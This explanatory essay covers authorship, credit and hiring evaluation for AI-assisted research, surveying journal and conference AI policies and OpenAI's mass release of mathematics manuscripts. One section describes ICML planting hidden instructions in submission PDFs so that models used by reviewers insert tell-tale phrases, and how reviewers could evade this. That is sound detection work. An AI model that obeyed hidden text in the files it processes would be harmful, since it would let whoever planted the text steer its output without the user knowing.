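# Credit for research done with AI assistance, and how to evaluate the researchers who did it

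## What research credit does and how AI assistance changes it

Research credit is the recognition researchers get for scientific work. Most of it goes to the people named in the byline, the list of authors at the top of a paper. Hiring committees, funders and fellowship programmes look at the same names when they decide whom to back. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good deal of the code and text that goes into papers, and also run experiments. A paper with one name on it may be the work of one person alone, or of one person and a model that did most of the programming, and the two can look alike in print.

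### What a byline does

A name on a byline gives that person credit, makes them responsible for the contents and serves as evidence of their skill.

Scientists without credit for their work cannot secure appointments, promotions or funding, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), which repeats the economists Dasgupta and David's 1994 description of credit as "the currency of the realm". Since the mid-19th century, researchers have claimed credit mainly by publishing in journals. Being first matters enough that the sociologist Robert Merton described disputes over priority as "frequent, harsh and ugly".

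Definitions of authorship vary between fields, but they usually require original content, a substantial contribution and accountability (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026, *greCAPTCHA*). Accountability means the authors must answer for the work if someone finds an invented reference or a bug in the analysis.

The use of bylines as evidence is less explicit. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, describe how recruiters have long treated a paper in a respected journal as a sign of expertise, often without looking further. The organisers of ICLR, a major machine learning conference, acknowledge this use in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, where they list helping institutions to allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power among the purposes of peer review.

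These uses all relied on the assumption, never quite true, that anyone who could produce a sound paper must have understood it. *Return of the solo author* (2026) points out that contributors who appear on no author list have long been common. Still, many papers carry a contribution statement that describes what each named person did, so readers could see roughly how a team had divided the work. A model that does the programming and analysis for a single author doesn't appear in the author list or in the record of who has worked with whom. *Return of the solo author* finds a move back towards single-author papers, if anything strongest among the people least used to publishing alone, which would fit with models taking over work that coauthors once did.

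### What models and agents can do in a research project

An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task, such as coding and running an experiment, with little human direction. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could do the work of a "research intern", including well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. According to EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, OpenAI estimated in a second report in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished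 models. Pal and Park note that models now make progress on long-standing problems in several fields of mathematics. Clune (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, presents a system that went from idea to manuscript and got one paper through the first round of review at a machine learning workshop, though that workshop accepts 70% of submissions. A later system, which Ha (2026) describes in *The Agentic Scientist*, worked alongside human researchers on a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted. But Ha says that fully autonomous agents explore a narrow range of ideas and pursue small improvements. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, similarly found that 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks, had few new ideas, although they checked results reliably when they ran the code.

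How much the human does varies widely between projects. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of AI use in mathematics and machine learning research. At the lowest level, the researcher uses no AI. At the second, a chatbot answers questions; at the third, an editor plugin writes code or text for the researcher to approve; and at the fourth, an agent carries out one assigned task at a time. At the highest level, the researcher supplies a question and a plan, and an agent runs a series of experiments by itself while the researcher steers and audits the work. The team's longest unattended session lasted over 20 hours.

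Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that they followed up on the output in the chat (asking for a clarification, a check or a revision) after only about a third of requests. Some of them will have checked other outputs outside the chat. Harder work takes more human intervention. At OpenAI, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, and people still set the research priorities. "Made with AI" can therefore describe both a paper whose author asked a chatbot to explain a theorem and one whose author read a report on experiments that an agent had run overnight.

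### Why a good paper can come to mean less

An evaluator cannot see ability directly and has to infer it from a signal, which is something visible, such as a paper, an essay or a test score, that is more common among able people than among others. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies it to people who work as research assistants before a doctorate, whose output is a noisy signal of their ability and effort. A signal is informative only if less able people find it harder to produce. If a tool makes it easy for everyone to produce, it no longer distinguishes able people from others, however good the work is.

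A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a research post and 100 of them are strong. Before AI, 80% of the strong candidates and 10% of the others can produce a good paper. With AI, those rates rise to 95% and 60%.

| | Strong candidates with a good paper (of 100) | Other candidates with a good paper (of 900) | Chance that someone with a good paper is strong |
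|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 90 | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% |
| With AI | 95 | 540 | 95 ÷ 635 = 15% |

Before AI, a good paper raised the chance that a candidate was strong from 10% to 47%. Now the same paper raises it only to 15%, even though more of the strong candidates have one. This is because strong candidates used to be eight times as likely as other candidates to have a good paper and are now about 1.6 times as likely. The committee also has 635 good papers to read, up from 170.

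The lack of a good paper, meanwhile, is slightly stronger evidence than before that a candidate is not strong. The chance that someone without one is strong falls from 2.4% in the old situation to 1.4% in the new one. In this way, a good paper can become an entry requirement rather than a distinction.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on AI helping weaker candidates more than strong ones and on the committee keeping its old idea of a good paper. If the committee raised the bar until 60% of strong candidates and 10% of the others could clear it with AI, a paper above the bar would again mean a 40% chance that the candidate is strong. Whether such a bar exists in a given field is an empirical question. ICLR's organisers are not optimistic about the lower end of the range, where they say models produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot understand or verify the main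 claims, at a time when submissions were already growing fast. Real signals have also weakened in this way outside research. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks on an online labour platform fell by 52% after an AI writing tool arrived.

A second signal, such as an interview, can make up for the loss. Suppose the committee interviews everyone who has a good paper, and all the strong candidates pass while 80% of the others fail. That leaves 95 strong candidates and 108 others, so the chance that a candidate who passes is strong is back to 47%.

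Pal and Park model this situation as a game in which applicants choose how to prepare and recruiters choose whom to hire. An applicant either studies the field deeply, which takes more effort, or studies it shallowly and uses AI to produce papers. Recruiters see only the number of papers and the result of an interview. Applicants with deep understanding always pass the interview, and those without it fail with probability τ (tau), so τ measures how well the interview detects shallow understanding.

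Suppose a recruiter hires only people who have many papers and pass an interview. A high-potential applicant will have many papers whether or not they study the field deeply. If the job is worth W to them and deep study takes extra effort equivalent to δ, then deep study yields W − δ. Without it, they get the job only if the interview misses their lack of understanding, which happens with probability 1 − τ, so the shallow route is worth (1 − τ)W on average. Deep study is worthwhile when τW is at least δ, so a better interview or a more valuable job makes people more likely to learn the field.

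The same game has bad outcomes too. In one, nobody studies deeply, so recruiters learn nothing from a passed interview and hire no one. An applicant who did study would put in the effort and still look like a lucky AI user. In another, recruiters value papers so much that a long list alone justifies a hire. The interview then stops mattering, and every applicant who has a choice takes the shallow route. The model is theoretical, and it makes applicants choose between depth and AI, while a real doctoral student can have some of both. But it does show that recruiters' habits are part of the problem, because applicants have no reason to offer anything except volume if that is what recruiters keep rewarding.

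*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* predicts that evaluators will adapt by giving less weight to routine tasks and more to novel ones that a model cannot do. A junior researcher's year as a research assistant would count less as proof of technical execution and more as proof of curiosity and critical thinking. But the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months suggests that the set of tasks a model cannot do keeps shrinking.

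### Credit, blame and evidence of skill

Arguments about AI-assisted work often fail to separate who deserves credit for it, who is responsible for its errors and what it shows about a person. Another hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A doctoral student thinks of a question, whether a model's written reasoning gives any warning before the model cheats on a programming task, and designs a comparison to answer it. An agent writes the code, runs six experiments and drafts the results. She reruns two of the experiments, rewrites the draft and publishes it under her name alone. A reader then finds a bug in the fifth experiment.

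She deserves credit for the question, the design and the checks she made. She is also fully responsible for the bug, although she didn't write the line that caused it. The paper is decent evidence that she can frame a research question, but almost no evidence that she can program.

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) look at recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They divide a project into formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it to human readers. They suggest that as models do more of the solving, credit for discovery may shrink while credit for formulating, verifying and explaining grows. They also insist that checking an idea is different from having thought of it, so if a model supplied the key lemma (a smaller result on which the main proof depends), the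 lemma is still an AI-assisted contribution after the authors verify it. They see no use in dividing a paper into human and machine percentages, since hours spent, words written and originality would each give a different split.

The remaining case is research in which the human did very little. At an editors' panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an audience member asked who gets the credit if a powerful system produces correct and creative research but cannot be a coauthor. Two panellists, Wang and Xie, accepted that a model may eventually supply a major share of the intellectual work and that current rules do not provide for this, but the panel did not settle who should get the credit.

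Responsibility is easier to assign, at least in principle. The panel's reason for keeping models off bylines was accountability, and Wang separated making an intellectual contribution from being able to approve a submission and accept responsibility for it. The human authors are therefore responsible for everything, but it is less certain that they are able to be, since anyone can tick a box that says they take responsibility. Payan and colleagues propose testing for what they call capacity to verify, the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to critically assess the content behind their own contributions. The student above might well have this capacity, but as the bug shows, she may not have used it on every experiment.

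The dispute is sharpest over evidence of skill. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) discuss the view that if the output is better, how it was made is secondary. Computer help counts as doping in competitive chess because the game exists to test unaided reasoning, whereas science exists to produce knowledge. This is a fair argument for publishing a good paper regardless of who or what wrote it, provided others can trace how the result was produced. The argument is weaker for hiring, where a committee is predicting what someone will do next. Castellacci and colleagues argue that past output predicts this less well when the committee cannot separate the person's contribution from the machine's. The committee may then select skilled users of AI over skilled researchers.

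A hiring committee still has to find out what each applicant would add, even if the new hire will have the same models at work and the employer cares only about the combined output. The other applicants would have those models too. Skill at directing agents would count as part of what an applicant adds.

### How to read an AUC

Researchers who test whether a score picks out the right people often report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a random candidate who was selected scored higher than a random candidate who wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and an AUC of 1 means every selected candidate scored higher than every unselected one.

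Suppose a fellowship programme scores five applicants on a coding test. It selects two, who scored 9 and 6, and turns down three, who scored 7, 4 and 2. Pairing each selected applicant with each unselected one gives six pairs. The selected applicant scored higher in every pair except the one with scores of 6 and 7, so the AUC is five out of six, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

The two groups can be any two that a score ought to separate. In the earlier example, having a good paper separates strong candidates from the others with an AUC of 0.85 before AI and 0.68 with it. The AUC before AI is high even though a candidate with a good paper had only a 47% chance of being strong, because an AUC doesn't depend on how rare strong candidates are. If only one candidate in a hundred were strong, the AUC would still be 0.85, but a candidate with a good paper would have about a 7% chance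 of being strong. When the groups are selected and unselected candidates, a high AUC means that the score matches the selectors' choices, which may have been bad.

Payan and colleagues asked 31 researchers to answer eight model-written questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper, with 15 minutes for each set. The scores separated own papers from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about nine times in ten. The test strongly separated people who had worked on a paper from people who had not, but the experiment did not include people who had an agent write a paper and then spent a week studying it. They would be harder to tell from real authors.

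## Check what the journal or conference allows

Journals and conferences set their own rules on AI, and authors should read them before they start writing. Most venues ask for a statement about AI use, which an author can add on the day of submission. But at least one requires humans to write the text, and an author who learns this at the deadline has to rewrite the paper. Venues largely agree about who is responsible for a paper but differ on how much of the AI's work the authors have to report.

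### What most venues agree on

Almost all journals and conferences do not allow AI systems to be listed as authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journal editors, took this position less than three months after ChatGPT came out. It pointed out that an AI tool cannot be held accountable for the work, declare a conflict of interest, or manage a copyright agreement. The human authors are liable for any breach of publication ethics, even in the parts a tool produced.

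*Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026) gives an idea of how common this position is, based on the author instructions of 100 leading neurology journals in July 2025. Of these, 97 barred AI authors, 96 required authors to disclose AI use and 93 allowed AI help with writing. The three that didn't bar AI authors had no AI policy. The journals agreed less about what a model may produce, with 77 allowing AI-generated content and only 37 allowing AI-generated images.

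A journal or conference that bans AI authors may still allow research done by AI. In its policy for the 2026 conference, ICLR considered the extreme case of a model producing an entire piece of research. The organisers still required a human author, for accountability, and asked for disclosure as with any other use of AI.

### Journals

In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals and revised its guidance on scientific misconduct. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* sets out general principles for authors, editors and reviewers. Anyone who uses AI should disclose which tool they used and what they used it for. Editors and reviewers should not upload a manuscript to a system that cannot guarantee confidentiality, unless the authors have explicitly agreed. Each journal should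 also have its own AI policy and publicize it.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* asks for disclosure in the cover letter and the paper. It also rules out AI-generated material as a primary source, so an author cannot cite a chatbot's answer as evidence for a claim. Failure to disclose AI use may warrant corrective action and can count as misconduct in some circumstances. These rules bind an author only if the journal adopts them. In the neurology survey, 14 of the 100 journals cited ICMJE, although far more had similar rules.

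Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sorts AI uses by risk in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026):

- Green uses, such as polishing language or removing duplicate data, do not affect scientific judgement.
- Amber uses, such as suggesting an experimental approach or recommending a statistical test, bring in new intellectual content, so the authors must check and disclose them.
- Red uses are forbidden. They include fabricating data, and also generating hypotheses or conclusions and presenting them as human work.

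That last example implies that an author may use a model's hypothesis if they say where it came from. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* is stricter in places. It tells authors not to use AI to write entire manuscripts or interpret data, and to declare AI copy editing, which the publisher used to exempt. An author submitting to *Nature* is safest declaring all AI use.

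*Science* was much stricter at first. It banned AI-written text until November 2023, when it began to accept such text if authors disclosed it, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. The *Science* journals now have different rules for different uses of AI, according to Manusights, a website on journal submission. For example, authors need not mention using a model to tidy code without changing what it does, but if a model writes code that does something new, they must describe this in the methods section and give the model's name and version.

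Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* makes a similar distinction for prose. Authors need not declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but they must disclose AI edits that substantially change sentence structure or reorganise part of the text. Elsevier also exempts assistive technology that disabled authors use only for accessibility. It lists a section generated "without genuine intellectual contribution from the author" as an example of inappropriate use.

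| | May AI be an author? | Uses allowed | What to disclose, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | No | Help with producing the work, if the authors review and edit the output | The tool and how the authors used it, in the cover letter and the paper |
| COPE | No | Writing, images, data collection and analysis | The tool and how the authors used it, in the methods or a similar section |
| Springer Nature, including *Nature* | No | Language and structure; also methods and data exploration, with human checks. Generally no AI-generated images | Research uses in the methods; writing and copy editing in an AI declaration at the end |
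| *Science* | No | Drafting, translation, code and data analysis. AI-generated images need the editors' permission | Drafting and translation in the acknowledgments; new code and data analysis in the methods; a note in the cover letter. Language polishing is exempt |
| Elsevier | No | Summarising literature, organising and improving text, some explanatory images. No AI-generated images of experimental results | Writing help in a separate declaration; research uses, including code, in the methods. Basic grammar checks are exempt |

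Journals mostly leave penalties to their ordinary misconduct procedures. Springer Nature applies its existing research integrity processes, and Elsevier warns that invented references may lead to rejection. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that COPE, in its new 2025 retraction guidelines, tells journals to retract published work when they find misrepresentation, including undisclosed use of AI.

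Journals' rules on disclosing AI use may become more alike. STM, a trade association of academic publishers, announced in *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* that it is drafting a common standard with COPE and two international science bodies. Until publishers adopt one, an author who moves a paper to another journal may have to rewrite the disclosure.

### Machine learning conferences

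Machine learning researchers and many AI safety researchers publish mainly at conferences, which revise their rules every year. The three largest general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

In 2025, NeurIPS did not require authors to declare AI use for writing, editing or formatting, but invited them to report it in a separate survey. They had to describe a model's part in implementing the method only if that part was important, original or non-standard. NeurIPS (2026) kept that test for the main track, extended it to agents and added "basic code assistance" to the exemptions. The track for position papers, which argue for a view about what people should do, is much stricter and requires human authors to write substantially all of the text.

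ICML allows AI in writing and research and only encourages authors to explain notable uses. For 2026, ICLR asked authors to disclose any use of a language model. For 2027, its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires them to disclose use in research tasks, such as refining hypotheses and implementing methods, but only recommends disclosure for drafting and editing.

In the table, a desk rejection is a rejection by the organisers without full peer review.

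| | May AI be an author? | Uses allowed | What to disclose, and where | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | No | Any suitable tool | Important, original or non-standard uses in the method, in the experimental setup section | NeurIPS can revoke publication, for example over unchecked AI-made references |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No | Any tool | The same, now including agents | Invented citations breach the Code of Conduct; NeurIPS can reject papers or revoke publication for ethics violations |
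| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | No: humans must write the paper | Research for the paper; copy-editing of the text | Any AI use in preparing the paper, at submission, with a statement that the authors kept to the rule | Possible desk rejection of all the authors' work in the track |
| ICML 2026 | No | Writing and research | Nothing compulsory | Desk rejection for hidden instructions to AI reviewers; low-quality AI-generated papers can cost the authors all their submissions |
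| ICLR 2026 | A human author must be accountable | Writing and research | Any use, in the paper and the submission form | Desk rejection for extensive undisclosed use |
| ICLR 2027 | The authors answer for everything | Writing and research | A list of research tasks, in a compulsory section of the paper and the submission form | Possible desk rejection for a substantial falsehood, plagiarism or misrepresentation by a model |

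ICML has light disclosure rules, but if a group submits what the organisers call "AI slop", ICML may reject every paper by anyone named on that submission, even those who knew nothing about it. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warn heads of research groups in particular, because their names are often on many papers at once. ICLR also punishes careless use of AI. In its 2026 round, it desk-rejected papers with invented references and treated these as an ethics violation by the authors.

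### Why venues disagree about disclosure

The NeurIPS main track treats AI much as it treats other software. Readers need to know when a model shapes the method, and the handbook's example is a paper about using one as a search heuristic, a way of deciding which solutions to try next. They gain little from learning that a chatbot corrected the grammar, and thousands of authors don't have to write a statement saying so. But "non-standard" depends on what everyone else does. As more people have agents run their experiments, the practice becomes standard and fewer authors have to mention it, so readers could learn less about AI use as it becomes more common.

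ICLR based its 2026 rule on its Code of Ethics, which says that authors must acknowledge all contributions to the research and that contributors should expect to receive credit. A model has no career to advance, so a better reason to disclose its use is that readers who don't know about it will credit the authors with the model's share of the work. ICLR's organisers also hope that the 2027 disclosures will show the community how AI is changing research. However, a disclosure rule depends on authors' honesty and takes up their time.

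The position paper track restricts AI use in writing but not in research, almost the reverse of ICLR's priorities for 2027. Its chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, defended the rule in a blog post for NeurIPS. They argue that AI-generated text is often slick but can stray far from what the authors meant, leaving reviewers to do the checking that the authors skipped. If the text is coherent, it is still unclear who deserves the credit. The chairs accept that a careful author could verify every line and use AI only to rephrase their own ideas, but reviewers who receive a plainly AI-generated paper can't tell whether its author took that care. They also see little benefit to the research community from heavy AI use in papers whose whole purpose is to argue.

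When the chairs tested a detector for AI text, they sorted common uses of AI by whether each broke the rule. They counted proofreading and light copy-editing as clearly allowed, and heavy line editing, reorganising an argument and translation as borderline. Having a model write a passage from a one-sentence plan clearly broke the rule, as did making minor edits to a passage a model wrote.

The main objection is that this takes a useful tool away from people who would use it well. The chairs accept that careful use of AI can make researchers more productive. Authors who write English as a second language would lose the most, because the help they are most likely to need, translation and heavy line editing, is in the borderline group. An author who works out an argument in Portuguese and then uses a model to translate it has done all the intellectual work, but still can't be sure that the paper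 complies.

Some evidence on how many researchers depend on AI help with writing comes from a survey of reviewers. ICML surveyed people who had reviewed for it in 2025 before choosing its 2026 rules for reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 70% of respondents were likely to use a model to polish their own text. About 40% would be hampered without AI help with writing and might stop reviewing. Only about one in seven of the people ICML contacted replied, so the true shares could be quite different. Conference papers are longer and harder to write than reviews, which suggests that authors need this help at least as much.

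The position track's rule probably spares reviewers some bad text. It helps less with assigning credit, because an author can have a model work out the argument and then write it up by hand. The track lets authors use AI in the research behind a paper and asks them to state how they used it in preparing the paper, so readers still rely on the author's honesty to learn about such a case. ICLR's approach of asking about hypotheses, methods and interpretation seems better suited to empirical work, where most of the value lies in the experiments. A hiring committee can also learn the most from this approach about what the authors did themselves.

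### One project at three venues

The doctoral student in the earlier example had an agent write the code, run six experiments and produce a first draft. The student then reran two of the experiments and rewrote the draft.

For the **NeurIPS 2026 main track**, she does not have to mention the agent's draft. It is less clear whether she has to mention its work on the experiments. An agent that writes all the code and runs everything goes beyond basic code assistance, so a cautious author would describe it in the experimental setup. An author who considers agents standard equipment by now could reasonably defend leaving it out. She is responsible for the bug in the fifth experiment whether or not she mentions the agent.

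**ICLR 2027.** The paper needs a section on AI use, where the student has to report that the agent implemented her methods. If its draft also interpreted the results, she has to report that too. ICLR recommends disclosing the drafting but doesn't require it. ICLR's sample statement includes a sentence that the authors have reviewed all AI-assisted work, which she could not honestly copy if she had checked only two of the six experiments. The bug could also be more serious here than an ordinary mistake, because ICLR treats a substantial falsehood produced by a model as an ethics violation by the authors.

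**NeurIPS 2026, position papers.** A report of six experiments belongs in the main track, and the position track may reject it for that reason alone. If she instead uses the results in a position paper arguing that AI developers should monitor their models' written reasoning, the agent's experiments are acceptable as supporting research. But if the agent also drafts the argument and she only lightly edits it, she breaks the rule and cannot truthfully sign the statement that the track requires. A thorough rewrite of the agent's draft might be allowed, but the chairs' categories don't settle it. She would do better to write the argument herself and use a model only to proofread it.

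Authors often don't know where a paper will be published, since a paper that one conference rejects usually goes to another. If the student writes the text herself and notes every research task the agent did, she can meet the AI rules at all three venues.

### The 497 papers that ICML rejected

In March 2026, ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, to punish authors who had broken its rules by using AI to review other people's papers. The decision did not depend on how they had written their own submissions, though readers could easily assume from headlines such as Newser's *AI Conference Balks at Nearly 500 Papers for Improper AI Use* (2026) that AI had written the rejected papers.

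Every ICML submission must name a qualified author as a reviewer for the conference, if it has one. In 2026, ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A prohibited it. Policy B allowed it for understanding a paper, finding related work and polishing a review, but not for judging the paper or writing the review. Authors could require Policy A for their own submission if those who were also reviewers were willing to follow it too. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

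*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML's organisers looked for violations. For each submission, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added text to the PDF, which a human reader would not see, instructing any model that processed the file to include both phrases in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer working without a model would almost never use the right two by accident. ICML did not use a general AI-text detector. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was mentioning it.

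The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. They deleted those reviews and rejected any submission for which one of these people was the named reviewer. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews broke the policy. The true number of violations was probably higher. In tests, most current models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time, but a reviewer could get round them by editing the output or removing the hidden text, and the method was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

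The case is therefore not evidence of how many ICML papers AI wrote, and ICML's authors were free to use AI in their own papers. But an author and any coauthors can lose a paper through a breach unrelated to its contents. An author therefore also needs to read the rules for reviewers before agreeing to review. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited AI help, but reviewers who use it must also submit their original, self-written assessment and a record of their exchanges with the model.

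## Decide who is an author and what each person did

Venue rules cover whether a model may write the text, but they rarely settle whose names go on the paper. A team whose agent did most of the work still has to decide which people count as authors and explain what each of them did. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* leaves the choice of authors to the people who did the work, not the journal, and advises them to make it while planning the project.

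### The four authorship criteria

ICMJE wrote its definition for medical journals, but it works as a test in other fields too. An author must meet all four criteria:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They gave final approval to the version to be published.
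4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

People who meet only some of these criteria belong in the acknowledgments. Anyone who meets the first should get the chance to meet the second and third, so a group can't drop a colleague from the byline by never showing them the draft.

The criteria don't require an author to have typed the code or the first draft. The doctoral student in the earlier example, who thought of the question, designed the comparison and rewrote an agent's draft, easily meets them. Authorship is harder to decide for other people on AI-heavy projects.

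Someone might only prompt an agent, giving it a well-known open problem and getting back a finished paper. Passing on a question that others had already asked is hardly a substantial contribution to conception, and a person who hasn't read the paper closely fails the second criterion too. They might also study the paper until they understand it, then write it up themselves. In a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted, Giovanni Mongardi argues that nobody could distinguish this from buying a finished paper, learning its contents and rewriting it, which all mathematicians consider unacceptable. He concludes that once AI can prove theorems, nobody can credibly claim to be the author of one.

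Someone who buys a paper takes credit from the person who wrote it and has to hide the purchase, whereas someone who prompted a model can say so, though whether they do depends on their honesty. The two papers still provide about the same evidence of skill, since each shows at most that the person understood an argument they didn't find.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, is more generous to some prompters. He would subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce and give credit for the human input that remains, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it decisively or taking responsibility for the mathematics. Someone who noticed a neglected question and put it in a form an agent could solve would deserve credit for that. But Guo subtracts the reproducible parts even when a human did them by hand, so a mathematician could spend a year on a proof and get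 no credit for it because a standard tool could have found it. This makes some sense for a hiring committee that wants to know what a candidate would add to the tools, but it is a strange way to record who did what.

ICMJE's first criterion doesn't mention checking, and ICMJE lists technical editing and proofreading among the activities that do not qualify anyone by themselves. A person who only checked the agent's output would therefore have to qualify through analysis or interpretation, for example by rerunning the experiments, finding one that was wrong and changing the conclusion. Counting that work as analysis or interpretation seems fair when checking was the most demanding thing any human did on the project. Someone who ran the agent's own tests and reported that they passed should be thanked in the acknowledgments.

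Running the research group or securing its funding does not alone qualify a supervisor as an author. But a supervisor who posed the specific question may well meet the first criterion. If an agent did everything between the question and the draft, the question could be a large share of the human thinking in the paper. The other criteria still apply. A supervisor who suggested the question in a meeting and first saw the paper on the day of submission hasn't reviewed it critically and shouldn't be an author.

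In *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, the Council of Science Editors says ICMJE's definition is not always practical as research teams grow more varied, and prefers a recommendation by McNutt and colleagues. Under that recommendation, drafting the paper is one of several ways to contribute, and creating new software is another. An engineer who built the software for a study would qualify as an author without having drafted or revised the paper, as long as they approved it and accepted accountability. If an AI agent wrote the software, the engineer would have to argue that specifying and testing it counts as creating it.

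ICMJE also expects each author to know which coauthors are responsible for which parts. A team can easily fail this when an agent writes the code, because each author may assume another has read it.

### Why models stay off the byline

A model can arguably meet the first two criteria, since it can design an experiment, analyse the data and draft the paper. The bans on AI authors rest on the other two. A model can write that it approves a manuscript, but nobody can hold it to that approval. ICMJE and COPE both exclude chatbots for this reason, and ICMJE also tells authors not to cite AI as an author.

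*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that scientists are accountable for their work in a way that AI agents are not. Neither scientists nor models can fully explain how they reached an idea, but others can question scientists, who lose their reputation if their answers prove unreliable. An agent will also answer questions about its work, but its answers may not reflect how it reached the result, and it faces no consequences if they are wrong. Readers who find a bug therefore need a person they can ask about it.

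Keeping models off the byline may give readers a false picture of who did the work. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that claiming human authorship for a proof that an AI system generated entirely would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work.

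A possible compromise is to keep the model off the byline but give it a citable identity in the contributor record, the data about who did what that accompanies a paper. Humans would remain responsible for everything. If a particular version of a model repeatedly made the same statistical mistake, other researchers could look up every paper it was used for.

Mo's proposed standards contain most of what such an identity would need, although she does not ask for one. Papers would give the model's name, exact version, instructions and settings, and the date of access. They would also name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious proposal for autonomous research systems. They want infrastructure that assigns credit and tracks accountability as humans and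 agents pass tasks to one another, and they suggest that agents may need reputations that others can verify cryptographically.

A researcher's identity links the work of a single career, but a model's identity would link unrelated projects by thousands of strangers, some of whom used it well and some badly. Readers could learn little from such a record about the quality of any one project, and the developer could advertise the total. Recording the model's version is worthwhile because it helps people trace faults, but a line in the AI disclosure is enough for that if publishers make it searchable.

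### The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an internal model, with results on 372 of the about 4,000 mathematical problems it had given the model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, that each paper has its own citation block, and that a human edited one of the write-ups for readability.

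OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists only "OpenAI" as its author and names no member of staff. It is hard to see who would qualify as an author of a typical manuscript in the collection under ICMJE's criteria. An employee who helped to pick 4,000 known problems did little to conceive the work on any one of them, and editing for readability doesn't count towards authorship. If nobody at the company understood a proof, nobody there could have reviewed it critically.

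Listing a company as the author doesn't solve this. ICMJE allows a group name on a byline, but the group must identify the members who take credit and responsibility, and each of them must meet all four criteria. OpenAI published in its own online repository, not a medical journal, so it didn't have to follow these rules. But some of these papers would probably have no author under the standard definition, which assumes that every paper has at least one person who qualifies.

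The company also took responsibility for the errors. On October 7 it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider this normal for mathematics at the frontier. Journals can take years to retract a paper, so the company's responsibility worked rather well for correcting mistakes.

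It worked less well as a replacement for a person who can explain the proof. A week earlier, an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, had published guidelines titled *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The guidelines describe the usual norm, which is that authors understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. When the work is important, they also give talks and answer colleagues' questions about it.

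The group recommends keeping this norm for any AI-generated result that a responsible mathematician fully understands. That person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. For results that nobody understands yet, the group says the AI developer should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, and put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls. The developer should also help pay for the work of understanding the results.

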